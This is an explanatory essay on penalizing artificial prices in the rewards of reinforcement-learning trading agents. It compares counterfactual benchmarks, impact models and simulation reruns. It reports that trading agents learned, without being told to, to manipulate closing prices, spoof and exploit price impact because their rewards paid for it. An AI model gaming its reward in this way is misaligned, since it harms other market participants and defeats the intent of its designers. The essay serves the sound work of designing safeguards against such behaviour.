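# Counterfactual price benchmarks for penalizing artificial prices in a trading agent's reward

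## What an artificial price is and how a reward could penalize it

A counterfactual price benchmark is an estimate of the price a market would have shown if one particular trader had sent no orders. Economists use such estimates to work out how far a manipulator moved a price. They could also be used in training an automated trader. Software that learns to trade by maximizing profit may learn that pushing a price earns more than predicting it. To discourage this, its designers could estimate the price without its orders, compare that with the price the market showed, and reduce its reward based on the difference. Most of the difficulty with this approach arises because nobody ever observes the price without the software's orders.

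A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that acts, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour over many rounds to raise the total. Programmers decide what the agent can observe, which actions it can take and how the reward works. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes an agent that trades a single stock in a simulated market. It observes yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds shares and whether it has unfilled orders. It can buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell, cancel or do nothing. Its reward is the dollar gain or loss each time it closes a position, minus a small cost for every message it sends to the exchange.

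Other designers score the agent continuously. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), the agent is a market maker, a trader that quotes prices to buy and to sell at the same time. At every step, the basic reward revalues its holdings at the mid price, halfway between the best offers to buy and sell. The usual remedy for oversized positions is an added penalty on inventory. With or without that penalty, the reward counts a price rise as profit whether the agent caused it or it would have happened anyway.

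An artificial price matters most when other contracts pay according to it. A published price that determines payments elsewhere is called a reference price, and a stock's closing price is a common example. Suppose an agent holds contracts that pay it $1 million for every dollar by which a stock's closing price rises. This $1 million per dollar is the agent's outside exposure. Without the agent's trades, the stock would close at $100.00. In the last ten minutes of the day, the agent buys 50,000 shares. It uses up the lowest-priced offers, other traders raise their quotes, and the stock closes at $100.40. The agent pays an average of $100.25 a share and sells all the shares the next day at $100.00, so it loses $12,500 on them but receives $400,000 more from the contracts than it would have without the trades.

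The figures are invented, but regulators know the pattern. Arthur, Broehm and Taylor, economists at the Brattle Group consultancy, described it in a comment on an anti-manipulation rule that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, proposed in November 2010. A trader accepts losses on the trades that set a price and makes more than that back on positions whose value depends on it. If the reward includes the contracts, the agent in the example scores $387,500, just as it would if it had earned the money through skill. Agents in simulated markets have learned manipulative schemes from such rewards without being told to.

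### The legal test

In US commodities law the question about the $100.40 would be whether it was an artificial price. The Commodity Exchange Act makes it a felony to manipulate the price of a commodity, future or swap, but it contains no definition of manipulation. The CFTC and the courts have supplied one over several decades. In September 2017 two lawyers at the firm Steptoe & Johnson, Mills and Dildei, in *The Necessity of Price Artificiality in Manipulation and Attempted Manipulation Claims*, set out its four parts. A plaintiff has to prove that:

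1. the accused had the ability to influence market prices;
2. an artificial price existed;
3. the accused caused it;
4. the accused specifically intended to cause it.

The CFTC and the courts define an artificial price as one that does not reflect the "legitimate forces of supply and demand". This definition depends mostly on the word "legitimate", because fifty thousand shares bought in ten minutes are also demand, and the price reflected them. Mills and Dildei argue from the defendants' side, against attempts to win cases on intent alone, and their account of what the law ought to require is partisan, but the four parts are the standard wording.

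A penalty on price gaps is meant to address the second part of the test, whether the price was artificial. What it directly measures is closer to the third part, how much of the observed price the agent caused. Treating a price as artificial because the agent moved it is a strong assumption, since honest trades move prices too. The first part needs no separate measurement, because an agent that cannot influence the price produces no gap. The penalty does not consider the fourth part, intent.

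Leaving intent out has some appeal when the trader is a program, because a price effect can at least be estimated without deciding whether software intends anything. Byrd points to the CFTC's guidance on spoofing, the practice of placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. The guidance exempts reckless conduct, so an agent that happens to learn the tactic during training may break no rule.

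### The penalty as a formula

The basic proposal is one line:

Rₜ = πₜ − k × |Pₜ − Bₜ|

Rₜ is the reward for time step t. πₜ is the agent's profit over that step in dollars, after fees, from its trades and any contracts its designers include in the account. Pₜ is the observed price, including any effect of the agent's orders. Bₜ is the benchmark, the designers' estimate of the no-order price, which is the price that would have held had the agent sent no orders. Pₜ − Bₜ is the gap. The absolute value bars ensure that pushing the price down is penalized as much as pushing it up, since a trader whose contracts gain when the close falls has an incentive to push it down. The designers choose the weight k, which is zero or larger and sets how many dollars of reward the agent loses for each dollar of gap. When k = 0, the reward is profit alone.

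With a perfect benchmark of $100.00 and k set at 1,000,000, the penalty for the purchase at the close is $400,000. That cancels the extra payment on the contracts and leaves the agent with a $12,500 loss on the shares, so it has no reason to make the purchase.

The formula doesn't specify how often to apply the penalty. A designer who cares only about the closing price can apply it once, at the close. If it applies at every step, a $0.40 gap that lasts for ten one-minute steps incurs ten times the penalty of one that lasts for a single minute, so the effect of a given k depends on how often the penalty applies. If πₜ leaves out the contracts, the agent gains no reward from raising the close to profit on them, though it may still profit by driving a price up and selling into the rise.

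### Three prices to measure from

The benchmark estimates the no-order price, which is one of three candidates for an undistorted price. Suppose a client had asked the agent's owner to buy 20,000 of those 50,000 shares that day, and this purchase alone would have lifted the close to $100.10. Suppose also that the company has just signed a deal that nobody outside the company knows about and that makes a share worth $101.00.

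The no-order price is then $100.00. The innocent-conduct price, which would have held if the agent had traded only for legitimate reasons, is $100.10. The fundamental value, what the share is worth given its future payoffs, is $101.00.

| Price to measure from | Level | Distance if the agent buys all 50,000 (close at $100.40) | Distance if it buys only the client's 20,000 (close at $100.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
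| No-order price | $100.00 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Innocent-conduct price | $100.10 | $0.30 | $0.00 |
| Fundamental value | $101.00 | $0.60 | $0.90 |

Fundamental value is a poor benchmark for this penalty. If the agent buys nothing, the close is a dollar away from fundamental value, and the more the agent buys, the smaller that distance becomes. A penalty on the distance would therefore shrink as the manipulation grew. The counterparty to the contracts still loses $400,000 because of purchases that had nothing to do with the company, even if a price nearer to fundamental value is better in itself. Fundamental value also can't be observed outside a simulation.

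The innocent-conduct price fits the legal definition best, because the client's order is legitimate demand and the other 30,000 shares are not. Using it as the benchmark does not penalize the honest trade. Arthur and colleagues suggest estimating it by identifying anomalous trades, which make no economic sense on their own, then removing or repricing them to see where the market would have settled. They think this is feasible in some places, such as organized electricity markets, where complete bid and offer data exist. They also warn that the method can fail. If a manipulator sets the day's opening price, later trades may cluster around it, and then the record doesn't show what the price would otherwise have been.

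A more basic obstacle to using this calculation in a training reward is that someone must first sort the agent's orders into legitimate and illegitimate ones. Designers who could do that reliably could penalize the illegitimate orders directly, without considering the price.

The no-order price needs no such sorting. It requires only removing everything the agent did, which makes it the natural choice for a formula that runs millions of times without legal review. Its drawback is that the client's honest order still leaves a gap of $0.10, as the last column of the table shows. Mills and Dildei observe that every order and trade can affect the price to some extent, and Arthur and colleagues note that efficient trading moves prices too, especially in thinly traded products. The penalty therefore applies to all influence on price, whatever the reason for it. At k = 1,000,000, the honest purchase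 would reduce the agent's reward by $100,000, or 5 percent of the order's value of about $2 million, and no broker could work on those terms. In this example, a weight large enough to deter the scheme at the close would also stop the agent from doing its ordinary job.

### Why a trading-cost term is a different charge

Many rewards already include a term for the effect of trading on prices, but an ordinary trading-cost term covers only the agent's own costs, which are fees and the worse price it gets because it trades in size. In the example, these costs are $12,500, and the profit figure already accounts for them. The term does not penalize the $0.40 lift in the close, which is income for this agent.

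Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) point out in *Learning Unfair Trading* that most honest traders avoid price impact because it is an indirect extra cost, while spoofers profit from it. A cost term therefore discourages honest traders from moving the price but has little effect on spoofers.

The rewards of execution agents show the difference. An execution agent buys or sells a large order, called a parent order, in many small pieces. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, trained one to buy within 30 minutes. For each purchase, its reward is the quantity times the difference between the starting price and the price it paid, minus a weight times the depth consumed, which is the volume of waiting offers that the purchase uses up. It also receives a large penalty for any shares still unbought at the end. The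 depth penalty is meant to discourage price impact, and it is closer to a gap penalty than anything else in the execution literature cited so far. But it counts only shares taken from the order book, so it misses how other traders respond and any order that the agent places and cancels before it trades. These omissions don't matter for a buyer who only wants the shares at a low price, since every price increase raises its cost, but they matter a great deal for an agent with a million dollars of outside exposure.

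According to *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026), many earlier studies trained agents in environments that ignore the agent's own effect on prices. The paper models this effect as a trading cost, which makes the agent's profits more believable and may reduce excessive trading. This leaves open what happens when the agent gains more from moving a price than it pays to move it.

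*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes an agent that learned to move the price even though its reward included a trading cost. Each trade of size v costs κv², where κ is a fixed number, and permanently shifts the market price by an amount proportional to v raised to the power 0.1. Twenty equal purchases therefore raise the price twenty times as far as one does, while a single sale of the whole holding lowers it only about 1.35 times as far. The agent must end with no shares, so any profit has to come from moving the price. It settled on buying for twenty steps and selling everything at the last step. (Its preference for buying first is partly an artefact, because the reward, as printed, credits purchases. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first.) The gap between the market price and the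 price without the agent's orders is simple to compute in a model like this, because the no-order price is just the random part of the price path. At the end of the buying phase, the gap equals the sum of all twenty price increases. A gap penalty would count this against the agent, but the cost term cannot because it depends only on the size of each trade.

### Who has proposed what

Rewards that explicitly penalize a price's distance from some standard seem to be rare, and the clearest example had nothing to do with manipulation. In *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem*, Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a population of agents to trade with one another in an artificial market. Each agent's reward is its utility, which depends on its wealth and risk aversion, minus penalties for selling shares it does not own, running out of cash, a thin order book, and a market price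 that differs from fundamental value. This last penalty grows the longer the price stays on one side of fundamental value, which is known because the simulator generates it.

The penalty was meant to teach the agents a shared expectation that prices stay near fundamentals, so that the simulation would produce realistic price series. It would be a poor deterrent because it penalizes every agent for a departure from fundamentals, whoever caused it, including an agent whose last order pushed the price back towards value.

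Proposals that do target manipulation mostly penalize conduct. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues modelled a trader moving between levels of investment growth on a small grid, with honest and spoofing versions of each move. When every move cost about the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most grid positions. When they raised the cost of spoofing moves to 4.53 units to represent a regulator's fine, only honest moves remained optimal. The fine works because the modellers labelled the spoofing moves in advance. Byrd replaced the labels with a trained detector, which takes the agent's last twenty order actions and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how much they resemble spoofing. He then multiplies the reward for closing a profitable position by one minus the score. He concedes that such guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector can identify.

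That concession is the best argument for a gap penalty. A penalty on the price effect does not depend on the tactic, so it would cover schemes that nobody has thought to label, provided the benchmark is reasonably good.

Impact-adjusted valuation corrects the profit figure instead of adding a penalty. It values a holding at an estimate of what the holding would sell for, allowing for the trader's own impact on the price. This removes paper gains on a price the agent has raised itself, but it doesn't correct the payment on the contracts unless the designers revalue those too.

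Researchers who have seen trading agents learn to manipulate markets tend to propose safeguards in general terms. Tsaknaki and colleagues call for careful reward design and regulatory safeguards but do not specify what term to add to the reward. Byrd is more specific, suggesting that regulators could recommend or require that firms deploy a set of detectors as a good-faith effort to catch disruptive behaviour.

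Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a speech giving his own views that firms must train deep trading algorithms to behave consistently with the regulatory rule book (Hall, 2024, *Monsters in the deep?*). He pointed to research in which a neural network learns to follow a written constitution, and suggested that regulators or trading venues could require algorithms to incorporate their rules in a similar way. He was unsure that such a requirement was necessary, because human managers already answer for what their algorithms do. He also wanted tests of whether an algorithm values compliance itself or merely avoids getting caught.

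Hall did not say how to turn a rule against manipulation into a number that an agent can train on. A gap penalty would be one way to do it, but his remark in the same speech that "whatever measure is specified in the reward function is targeted" applies to it. If the measure is a proxy, he said, an algorithm that starts out aligned with the real goal may drift away from it. The gap between an observed price and an estimated one is only a proxy for artificiality, because honest orders also create a gap and because the benchmark is itself an estimate.

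## Ways to compute the price without the agent's orders

Designers can estimate the no-order price in three ways. They can take the observed price and subtract a model's estimate of how much the agent's trades moved it. They can predict the price from information those trades did not affect, such as the price before the agent started or the prices of similar stocks. Or they can train the agent in a simulated market and rerun the simulation without the agent.

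The methods can be compared on one small order, in which an agent buys 10,000 shares in five slices of 2,000, one minute apart. The stock trades at $100.00 before the order, each slice raises the price by 2 cents, and the price just after the fifth slice is $100.10. How much of that 10-cent rise the agent caused depends on how long each 2-cent increase lasts, which can't be determined from the observed price alone.

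### Subtracting modelled impact

Bouchaud (2009), in *Price Impact*, notes that a trader's second purchase is on average more expensive than the first because of the trader's own effect on the price. Turning that observation into a benchmark takes an equation, and Hey, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2023), in *Trading with Concave Price Impact and Impact Decay*, use a very simple one:

Pₜ = Sₜ + Iₜ

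Pₜ is again the observed price, Sₜ is the no-order price and Iₜ is the large trader's impact, which depends on all its trades so far. Solving for Sₜ gives the benchmark, Bₜ = Pₜ − Iₜ. The designers can observe Pₜ and have a complete log of the agent's trades, so they need only a formula that converts the log into Iₜ.

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, divide trading time into equal intervals and split impact into two parts. They write their equations for a seller. For a buyer the signs flip:

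Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ + random move + τ × g(nₖ/τ)

price paid in interval k = Pₖ₋₁ + h(nₖ/τ)

Here nₖ is the number of shares bought in interval k and τ is the interval's length, so nₖ/τ is the speed of buying. The function g is permanent impact, which stays in the market price. The function h is transient impact, which Almgren and Chriss call temporary. It raises the average price the buyer pays but disappears before the next interval, so it doesn't affect the next market price and the benchmark can ignore it.

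If g is proportional to speed, τ cancels and every share bought permanently raises the price by a fixed amount γ. The benchmark is then the observed price minus γ times the net number of shares bought. In the example, γ is a thousandth of a cent, the five slices account for all 10 cents, and the benchmark is $100.00. This is awkward for a penalty applied at every step, because an agent that keeps the shares for a year is penalized for the 10-cent gap all year, long after it stopped buying.

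Obizhaeva and Wang (2013), in *Optimal trading strategy and supply/demand dynamics*, let the effect fade. They model the order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. If sellers offer 1,000 shares at every cent, a purchase of 2,000 uses up two cents' worth and lifts the best offer by 2 cents. Other sellers then refill the book, more eagerly the further the price is from its resting level. In the original model part of the lift is permanent, which the example here sets to zero. The rest decays exponentially, in the form that Gatheral (2009), in *Price manipulation in models of the order book*, gives for it. With several slices the impacts add up:

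Iₜ = λ × Σ xᵢ × e^(−ρ(t − tᵢ))

The agent buys xᵢ shares at time tᵢ. Each share lifts the price by λ at the moment of purchase, and this lift decays at rate ρ, so its half-life is 0.693/ρ.

With a five-minute half-life, each slice's 2-cent lift loses about 13 percent of its remaining value every minute. When the fifth slice goes through, the first slice's lift has faded for four minutes to 1.15 cents. The later slices contribute 1.32, 1.52, 1.74 and 2.00 cents, so the total is 7.7 cents and the benchmark is about $100.02. With a two-minute half-life, the total is only 5.6 cents and the benchmark is about $100.04.

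| Half-life of each lift | Impact left just after the fifth slice | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 10.0 cents | $100.000 |
| 27.03 minutes | 9.5 cents | $100.005 |
| 5 minutes | 7.7 cents | $100.023 |
| 2 minutes | 5.6 cents | $100.044 |
| 0.90 minutes | 3.6 cents | $100.064 |

The longest and shortest half-lives in the table come from Obizhaeva and Wang's illustrations of how much a large buyer saves by timing purchases around the refilling of the order book. Across that range, the gap on this order varies by a factor of more than two and a half, and so would the penalty. The observed price is $100.10 in every row. If the agent's impact has partly faded, something else must have raised the price by a few cents in those four minutes. The subtraction attributes that remainder to news or other buyers without direct evidence of either.

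Both formulas make impact proportional to size. Data on large orders point to a curve instead. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, review the studies and give the expected impact of a parent order as the square-root law:

I(Q) = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares in the order and V the number the whole market trades daily. The volatility σ is the typical daily price move as a fraction of the price, and Y is a constant of about 1. Suppose the stock in the example trades 4 million shares a day and typically moves 2 percent. The agent's 10,000 shares are 0.25 percent of volume, the square root of that is 5 percent, and 5 percent of 2 percent is 0.1 percent, or 10 cents. This matches the total in the example, but the price rise from each slice differs because the law also holds part-way through an order. The first slice would lift the price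 by 4.5 cents and the fifth by only 1.1.

The square-root law doesn't include time, so it would still give 10 cents if the agent waited ten minutes between slices, whereas exponential decay with a five-minute half-life would leave 2.7 cents.

The square-root law describes an average over many orders. Caccioli and colleagues write that the realized impact of an ordinary order is almost invisible among other price moves and quite often has the opposite sign. The law also requires orderly trading, with the order below about a fifth of market volume. In the example stock, roughly 51,000 shares change hands in an average five minutes, so 10,000 is already at that limit. The 50,000 shares bought in ten minutes to lift the close, in the previous section's example, would be about half the volume in this stock. Caccioli and colleagues expect such aggressive trading to have an impact far above what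 the law predicts. A benchmark built on the law would then be too close to the observed price, and the penalty would be too small in the cases it is meant for.

It is also unclear how much of the impact is permanent. Caccioli and colleagues call the existence and size of a permanent part controversial. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) reports that data suggest the permanent and transient parts are of the same order of magnitude. If half of each 2-cent lift were permanent and the other half faded with a five-minute half-life, the benchmark in the example would be $100.01.

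Hey and colleagues combine curvature with decay. They let the agent's past volume fade first and then apply a curved function to what is left. They fitted this to parent orders from the investment firm Capital Fund Management, and the version that best balanced accuracy against simplicity has one fast and one slow decay, each with a curve close to a square root. (How far anyone can trust such fits is a question about trading data, which a later section takes up.)

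All of these formulas assume that, without the agent, the market would have followed the same course minus the modelled impact. They also take executed trades as their input. A spoofing agent's cancelled orders do not appear in its trade log, so their modelled impact is zero and the benchmark equals the manipulated price. To catch spoofing by subtracting impact, designers would need a model in which unexecuted orders also move prices.

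### The test for profitable round trips

*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) shows which price impact formulas allow price manipulation. It defines a round trip as a sequence of trades in one asset whose purchases and sales cancel, and price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit for a trader with no special knowledge of where the price is going. Its main result is that if trades affect the price in the same way in every period, permanent impact must be proportional to trade size to rule out price manipulation. Any other shape allows a round trip with a positive expected profit, given enough periods to trade in.

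Their proof constructs the trade. When small orders move the price more per share than large ones, the trade is to buy in small pieces and sell in a large one, as Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned to do. With enough repetition, the profit exceeds any fixed fees.

Transient impact is less restricted. If permanent impact is proportional to trade size, the immediate lift can follow almost any curve, provided that equal purchases and sales have opposite effects and the lift is at least half the permanent one. But proportional formulas can still let a trader profit from their own price impact if the market's depth changes over time. Huberman and Stanzl describe a $10 stock for which each unit bought lifts the price by $1 in the first two periods and trades have no effect in the third. A trader buys one unit at $11 and another at $12, then sells both at $12 and makes $1. Buying ten units each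 time would make $100.

Gatheral applied the same test to impact that fades. The Obizhaeva–Wang model passes, but a model with the same exponential decay fails if impact grows with the square root of trading speed. In Gatheral's example, a trader buys slowly for five-sixths of the period, sells five times as fast in the last sixth, and makes a small profit. The model that Hey and colleagues use removes this profit by applying the curve to accumulated volume that fades over time, rather than to each trade separately. Mastromatteo and Bouchaud (2014) derive the square-root law from a different model of the order book and prove that no round trip is profitable in it either.

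If impact grows as size to the power δ and fades as time to the power −γ (unrelated to the γ above), it passes the test only if δ and γ add up to at least 1. Gatheral cites estimates of about 0.6 for δ and 0.4 for γ, which sum to about 1, so a slightly lower value of either could fail the test.

An agent that trains against a formula with a free-money loop will learn to exploit the loop, whether or not the real market contains it. Such a formula can also distort the benchmark. When permanent impact is proportional to size, buying shares and later selling them all leaves no net permanent impact. Under a formula like the one in Tsaknaki and colleagues' model, buying shares in twenty orders and selling them all in one leaves a large modelled impact. If the real price has meanwhile returned to where it started, the benchmark falls far below it, and the reward keeps penalizing an agent that holds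 no shares.

A market that passes the test can still be manipulated, because the test covers only profit from the round trip itself. It does not rule out an agent losing $12,500 on its shares to earn $400,000 on contracts.

Nicolai and Risteska (2025) found in *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* that a trader can also profit from funds that follow a published rule to cut their holdings when recent prices have been volatile. The trader pushes a price up and back to raise measured volatility, which makes the funds sell, and trades around the sales. In one calibration with a single asset, a 126-day horizon and funds sized at one day's trading volume, such profits were possible in 66.8 percent of the conditions they drew, even though the market's impact formula passed the Huberman–Stanzl test. A benchmark that subtracts only the agent's own impact therefore treats the funds'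 sales as ordinary market moves, although they would not have happened without the agent.

### Valuing holdings at the benchmark

Correcting the profit figure instead of adding a penalty also requires an impact model. Imperial College London published the abstract of a talk on this by Kevin Webster, one of Hey's co-authors. In the talk, he proves that under the Obizhaeva–Wang model, valuing holdings at the mid price mechanically inflates profit through the trader's own impact. This extra profit shrinks as the impact fades, or vanishes when the trader sells.

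The size of the inflation follows from the cash account in Hey and colleagues' paper. An agent's wealth is its cash plus its Q shares multiplied by whatever price the designers use. The cash is the same either way, so using the observed price instead of the benchmark raises wealth by

Q × (Pₜ − Bₜ) = Q × Iₜ

In the five-minute case, that is 10,000 shares times 7.7 cents, or about $770. If the agent then does nothing for ten minutes and the no-order price doesn't change, three-quarters of the impact fades and the agent loses about $580 of that reward. If the training episode stops right after the last purchase, the agent keeps the whole $770 for buying.

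Valuing the shares at the benchmark of about $100.02 removes the $770 without a separate penalty or a weight k to choose. In effect, the agent loses a dollar of reward per share held for each dollar of gap between the price and the benchmark, so the charge scales with what it stands to gain. For the client's honest order in the closing-price example, the charge would be $2,000, compared with $100,000 under the penalty.

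The same treatment works for the contracts. If the reward credits them as though the stock had closed at the benchmark, the agent gains nothing on them by pushing the close. This requires the designers to know about every contract, including those in the firm's other accounts, and to replace the cash actually received with the benchmark payout when computing the reward. Revaluation also doesn't affect profit the agent has already taken by selling into a rise it caused, because the agent no longer holds anything to revalue.

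Caccioli and colleagues proposed impact-adjusted valuation for a different purpose. They were concerned about funds that buy with borrowed money and look solvent only because their own buying raised the price. They would value a position at what a complete sale could be expected to bring in, which under the square-root law is an average price of

p × (1 − ⅔ × I(Q))

The factor is two-thirds because the first shares sell near the current price p and only the last take the full discount. For the 10,000 shares this gives $100.03. For a holder of 5 percent of a typical large company, I(Q) is about 6 percent, so the position is worth about 4 percent less than its value at the quoted price. Borrowing makes the problem much worse. By their calculation, a fund whose assets are nine times its own capital cannot expect to sell its whole position and repay its debt if the sale would move the price by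 more than about a sixth, and ordinary accounting does not show this risk.

The two valuations differ by about a cent in this example, but the sale discount depends on the shares the agent would still have to sell, while the benchmark depends on its past orders. If an agent bought its shares a year ago, its purchases may no longer affect the price, in which case the benchmark equals the observed price but the full sale discount still applies. If an agent holds no shares but has a large outside exposure, the sale discount is zero no matter how far its orders have moved the price.

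Caccioli and colleagues also suggest estimating σ and V over a long window, perhaps six months, and leaving out the most recent week, so that a panic doesn't raise the discount and cause more selling. For a reward designer, this also keeps the agent's trading this week from changing the parameters used to measure its effect.

### Predicting the price from outside the agent's trading

A designer who distrusts impact models can predict the price from data other than the agent's orders. The simplest prediction is the pre-trade price. If nobody knows which way the price will move next, as Almgren and Chriss assume, the best forecast of the no-order price is the price just before the agent started trading. Execution desks already record this price to compute implementation shortfall, their standard measure of trading cost. Implementation shortfall is the difference between an order's value at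 the starting price and what the trades actually cost or brought in. In the example, the benchmark is $100.00 and the gap is 10 cents, whatever the half-life.

Using the pre-trade price as the benchmark requires no formula for impact. It also captures effects that subtraction misses, including those of cancelled orders and the forced sales of rule-following funds. But it attributes to the agent every other price change since the agent started trading. If price moves grow with the square root of time, a $100 stock that typically moves 2 percent in a day moves about 20 cents in four minutes, twice the effect the designers want to measure. Over an hour, the typical move is nearly 80 cents. This error averages out over thousands of orders if the agent's orders are unrelated to the news, but for any single order the gap is mostly due to chance. An agent that trades all day, every day has no clean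 starting price, because yesterday's purchases may still be affecting it.

Prices of related instruments can remove some of the noise. The designers estimate from past data how the stock moves with, say, a market index, and carry the starting price forward:

Bₜ = P₀ × (1 + β × index return since the start)

If β, the stock's usual sensitivity to the index, is 1 and the index rises by 0.03 percent during the five slices, the benchmark is $100.03. The agent can still be penalized for price moves caused by news about the company itself. To cut the typical error from 20 cents to 10, the size of the agent's own effect, the index would have to explain about three-quarters of the variance in the stock's short-term moves.

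This method assumes that the relationship between the stock and the index holds on the day in question and that the agent's orders don't affect the index. The second assumption is doubtful for a large stock that is part of the index, and wherever other traders keep related prices in line by buying the cheaper instrument and selling the more expensive one. If the agent pushed the stock's price up, these traders would pass some of the increase on to the index. The predicted price would then rise too, and the gap between the actual and predicted prices would be too small. A later section covers experts who estimate undistorted prices for courts, who face the same choice of comparison.

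### Rerunning a simulated market

In a simulator, designers can remove the agent and see what happens:

1. Set up the simulated traders with their starting holdings, and fix the random numbers that drive the news and the traders' decisions.
2. Run the market with the agent and record the price at every step.
3. Reset everything to the same start, with the same random numbers, block the agent's orders, and run the market again.
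4. Use the price path from the second run as the benchmark. The difference between the two runs is the gap.

Running each episode a second time without the agent's orders gives the benchmark at every step and roughly doubles the simulation time. If all the simulated traders draw from one shared sequence of random numbers, removing a single order can shift every later draw, and the two runs will differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. To avoid this, each trader needs its own sequence, and so does the news.

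The simplest simulators add nothing to the subtraction method. Caccioli and colleagues simulate a fund selling a large position. Each day's price is the previous day's price plus the extra impact of that day's sales and a random move, so without the impact term the price is a random walk. Running the model with and without the sales just recovers its impact formula. A rerun is worth the effort when the simulated traders respond to one another, so that market makers change their quotes after a large order and other programs follow the trend. It then captures the effects of cancelled orders and chain reactions without a formula for them.

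Those responses also make the comparison noisier. One missing order changes who trades next and at what price, and after an hour the prices in the two runs may differ by more than the agent's push would explain. Designers can repeat the pair of runs with many sets of random numbers and average the differences, but the average measures the agent's typical effect, not the no-order price in the episode being rewarded.

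Designers who use a rerun assume that simulated traders react to orders the way real ones do, and that they would behave the same way in a market the agent had never entered. The second assumption fails if the traders learned alongside the agent, as the population that Hashimoto and colleagues trained learned from one another. Their habits would already reflect its presence, so blocking its orders for one run would show how traders used to the agent behave when it places no orders.

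Once the agent trades in a real market, the designers cannot rerun the day without its orders. They could delete those orders from a recording of the order book and replay the rest, but the recording would still include other traders' reactions to them.

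## Why there is no true value to check the benchmark against

Designers can never observe the no-order price they estimate, because the agent did trade. The market's records therefore don't show which of the previous section's benchmarks for the five-slice purchase, ranging from $100.00 to $100.06, is right.

If designers could measure fundamental value, they could check whether the agent's trading had moved a price away from it, even though it would make a poor target for the penalty.

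### How well anyone can measure fundamental value

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, the dividend will grow by 2 percent a year forever, and investors require a return of 7 percent on shares this risky. The share is then worth 5 / (0.07 − 0.02) = $100. If investors require 6.5 percent, it is worth $111. Nobody observes the required return, and a change in it of two hundredths of a percentage point would move the price by 40 cents, as much as the agent lifted the close.

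Any test of whether prices equal value also tests the model of required returns used to estimate value. The economist Eugene Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem. When a price differs from the model's estimate, the market or the model may be wrong, and the data don't show which.

Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, set this problem aside by assuming that the tester knows the required return exactly. He then imagined a stock market in which the typical pricing error is close to 30 percent of value, errors take about three years to shrink by half, and they cause three-quarters of the variance in monthly returns. Testers usually look for such errors in past returns, since a price that has risen too far should later fall back. But in this market the correlation between one month's return and the next is only −0.008. With fifty years of monthly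 data, the standard error of that correlation is 0.042, about five times the size of the effect. A tester would need just over 5,000 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the errors.

Summers also worked out what would happen if the tester could observe value directly. When shares are 28 percent too cheap, they earn an extra 0.56 percent a month on average, but monthly returns typically vary by 6 percent, so the tester still has only a 50 percent chance of rejecting the hypothesis that prices are right. The calculation shows that large errors could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that they exist.

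Black (1986), in *Noise*, proposed calling a market efficient if price is within a factor of 2 of value. He thought that at least 90 percent of markets meet this standard at least 90 percent of the time. Under this standard, a $100 share could be worth anywhere between $50 and $200. Black called the factor of 2 arbitrary and based it on intuition. He also wrote that because all estimates of value are noisy, "we can never know how far away price is from value".

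Three decades later, Bouchaud, Ciliberti and colleagues (2017), in *Black was right*, looked for evidence in futures prices since 1960 and in spot prices, which are prices for immediate delivery, since 1800. They compared each price with its trend over the previous 20 years and tested whether past moves predicted later ones. Moves over less than about two years tended to continue, while moves over longer periods tended to reverse. When they fitted a model of a price wandering around a central level, the typical distance from that level was a factor of roughly 1.5. An asset with 20 percent annual volatility takes about six years to move that far.

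Bouchaud and colleagues warn against taking the precise width seriously. Their central level also comes from past prices, so they measured how far prices stray from a long-run trend, which may itself differ from value. Still, a typical error of that size on a $100 share is tens of dollars, while the designers want to check an estimate of 40 cents.

A check that uses only the change in value during the agent's ten minutes of buying would cancel out a large error in the level, but it still requires an estimate of how much the news in those ten minutes changed the value. Making that estimate from the share index and related prices is the prediction method of the previous section, with the same errors.

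### When moving the price makes it more accurate

Even if the designers knew the exact no-order price and could therefore measure the agent's effect perfectly, the penalty would still fall on trades that make prices more accurate. The standard model of such trading, published by the economist Albert Kyle in 1985, shows this in a single round of trading.

Before trading, everyone expects a share to be worth $100, give or take a standard deviation of $10. One trader knows that it is worth $110. Other traders have no information, and their orders add up to a random number with a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. A market maker sees only the combined total of all orders and sets the price at $100 plus λ times that total. If the informed trader buys x shares, the average profit is

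x × (110 − 100 − λx)

Buying more earns the trader the gap between value and price on more shares, but raises the price of all of them. The most profitable order is x = 10/(2λ), which raises the price by λx = $5 whatever λ is. The average price is therefore $105, halfway between the $100 everyone believed the share was worth and the $110 the trader knew it was worth.

The size of the informed trader's order depends on λ. Competition leaves the market maker with no profit on average, so it sets λ just high enough to recover from uninformed traders what it loses to the informed one. That makes λ half of $10 divided by 10,000 shares, or 0.05 cents a share. The informed trader buys 10,000 shares and makes $50,000 on average.

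Without this order, the price would have been exactly $5 lower, so the agent is penalized for the full $5 gap. Yet the order brought the average price closer to value, from $10 away to $5 away. With a penalty weight of k, the agent's best order falls to 10,000 − k/2 shares, if the market maker keeps the same pricing rule. At k = 10,000 the agent buys half as much, and at k = 20,000 it buys nothing and the price stays at $100 on average. At the weight of 1,000,000 that deterred the scheme at the close, it would trade only if it knew the share was mispriced by more than $500.

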